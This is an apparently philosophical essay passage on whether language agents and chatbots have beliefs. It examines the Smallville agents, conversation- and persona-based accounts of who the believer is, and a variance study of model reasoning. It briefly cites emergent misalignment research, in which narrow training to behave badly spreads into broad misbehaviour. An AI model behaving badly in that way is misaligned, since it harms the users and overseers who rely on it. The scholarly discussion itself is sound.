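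The problem of frozen weights is smaller for language agents, which combine a language model with files that record observations, plans and goals. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that, according to almost every leading theory, these agents have beliefs and desires. Their main example is the residents of Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues created in 2023. Each resident has a written backstory and a "memory stream", a growing list of sentences about what has happened to it. A program selects important and relevant memories and passes them to a language model (GPT-3.5), which draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day. The agent can revise this plan when something unexpected happens.

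One agent's backstory included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited people around the town, asked what they would like to do, and used their suggestions in its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that an agent believes something if its memory stream contains a sentence stating it, and desires something if the stream contains a sentence stating that the agent desires it.

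They then go through the theories:

- The agent's invitations and plans fit Stalnaker's account, because they would tend to produce a successful party if its beliefs were true.
- For interpretationists, it is enough that the goal of holding a party makes sense of a long series of conversations that would otherwise have little in common.
- Fodor requires inner representations that can be true or false, have causal powers, and largely obey common-sense generalisations about belief and desire. The sentences in the memory stream appear to meet all three conditions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that the agent's language of thought is English.
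- Lewis's account should give the same result, because the designers built the agent to work as common sense says that people do.

The argument fails if human psychology determines the causal role of belief. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that someone who holds this view may deny that language agents have beliefs, because they differ so much from people internally. For example, an agent might praise a dull task for $1 without recording that it enjoyed the task, unlike the people in Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mention the familiar objection that such a view is chauvinistic, and the case of Rudolfo, the alien tax lawyer, supports that objection. But this doesn't show that common sense includes everything that matters about belief, and the Smallville agents fit common sense because their designers built them that way.

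The argument also faces a problem if belief requires feeling. If language agents feel nothing, they can be at most borderline believers on Schwitzgebel's account. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that we could know that visiting aliens had beliefs while still being unsure whether they were conscious. They also say that Schwitzgebel gives no argument that adding feelings explains belief better than dispositions to act and reason alone. They seem right about explaining behaviour, but Schwitzgebel is also describing what we normally expect of a believer, and a complete absence of feeling would differ greatly from that.

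Identifying the agent's beliefs with the sentences in its memory raises a further difficulty. To plan a party, the agent also needs to know that Valentine's Day is in February and that guests can't come unless someone tells them about it. Information like this is probably in the language model's weights, not in the memory stream. If it counts as belief, some of the agent's beliefs are in the weights, and we still have to decide what makes them beliefs. If it doesn't, the agent's recorded beliefs and desires are not enough to explain its plan.

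Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are more doubtful about language models on their own, since it isn't clear that their desires are stable enough for them to count as agents. Goldstein and Levinstein also consider instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires, because a small change in a prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour. They suggest that each conversation might produce a separate agent, so that a chatbot playing chess wants to win but has no interest in a poem it wrote in an earlier conversation. They also suggest that the model might have a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and that its answers vary because it doesn't always say what it believes.

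### Who is the believer?

If each conversation produces a separate agent, it is misleading to ask what "the model" believes. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we are talking to "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". He identifies these agents with virtual entities tied to the memory of a particular conversation, rather than with the abstract model or the hardware that runs it. The hardware is an unlikely candidate because one computer can serve many conversations, and different computers can produce different replies in the same conversation. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that this account concentrates on the mechanics of conversations and leaves out phenomenology, or what experience is like. This omission matters less for belief if the causal-role account is right, unless the role includes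 feelings.

Smallville gives a reason not to choose the model as the believer. All the residents use the same language model, but the resident planning the party knows about it before the others do. If the model were the believer, it would both know and not know about the party. It is much more natural to say that one resident knows and another doesn't yet.

The causal role of belief is also a reason to attribute beliefs to something smaller than the model. A belief has to combine with the believer's other attitudes and respond to her evidence. If one person tells a chatbot that a shop has closed while another asks it for directions there, the information can't affect the directions, because nothing connects the two conversations. Within a conversation, though, earlier text can affect every later reply. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) make a related argument for what they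 call the virtual instance view. They say that a model's attention mechanism, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, maintains something like psychological connections throughout a text.

Smolin and Wilder measured how much the beliefs within one conversation have in common. They gave Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 30 cases from each subject and had them write five separate pieces of reasoning about each case, without stating a final probability. They then continued each piece of reasoning five times, asking for a probability each time. For each case, they calculated

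B / (B + W),

where B is the variance in the probabilities due to differences between the pieces of reasoning, and W is the variance among answers that followed the same piece. The result was typically around 0.5, so the reasoning explained about half of the variation. If the average answers after different pieces of reasoning have a standard deviation of 0.1, for example, and the answers after any one piece also vary around their average by 0.1, the formula gives exactly 0.5.

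An observer could usually predict a model's answers better from other answers based on the same reasoning than from answers based on different reasoning about the same case. Answers based on different reasoning still helped, as we would expect if much of what the model relies on is in the weights that all its conversations share. The figure of 0.5 also covers only the differences between answers about the same case. If five conversations gave probabilities between 0.90 and 0.92, the reasoning could explain half of that variation even though all five agreed for practical purposes.

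Even given this result, the five conversations could belong to a single believer. A person might think about a patient on five different days and reach five different conclusions. But on Friday she can take account of what she thought on Monday, whereas conclusions reached in one of five simultaneous conversations can't influence the others. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum allow that one person can store inconsistent beliefs in separate fragments, so someone could treat the conversations as fragments of a single believer. But these fragments would be unusually isolated, since they couldn't affect each other even when the conflict between them mattered.

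A conversation may also be too large a unit to count as a single believer, since a user can ask a chatbot to play a doctor and then a quack who denies everything the doctor said. Beckmann and Butlin therefore propose two further candidates, both of which are personas, or characters that a model can take on. The instance-persona view identifies the believer with a character within one conversation, while the model-persona view identifies it with a character that the model can take on in many conversations. They draw on research into "persona vectors", which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits, and into emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly at one narrow task makes it behave badly much more widely. They regard both views as promising alternatives to the virtual instance view.

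Attributing beliefs to personas would help explain why Lampinen and colleagues' probe readings swung back and forth when two copies of a model argued. If each copy is a believer, neither copy's beliefs changed, and the probe tracked whichever copy was speaking. But if every character counts as a believer, a model that writes a play creates a believer for each role.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini face a similar problem with characters in novels. A novelist might carefully work out what each character would do, given the beliefs and desires she has imagined for them, but the characters don't believe anything. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare them to a marionette, and propose that a system has beliefs only if we can explain its behaviour without mentioning someone else's mental states about that behaviour. The marionette fails this condition because everything it does depends on what the puppeteer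 intends it to do.

Whether the quack meets this condition depends on what produces his lines. If the model believes that a quack would deny the diagnosis, and writes the denial for that reason, the quack is a marionette and only the model has beliefs. If training has given the model a character whose information and goals produce the answers directly, without the model having separate beliefs about what the character would say, the condition doesn't rule out that the character has beliefs. The quack's words could be the same in both cases, so researchers would have to look at how the model produces them.
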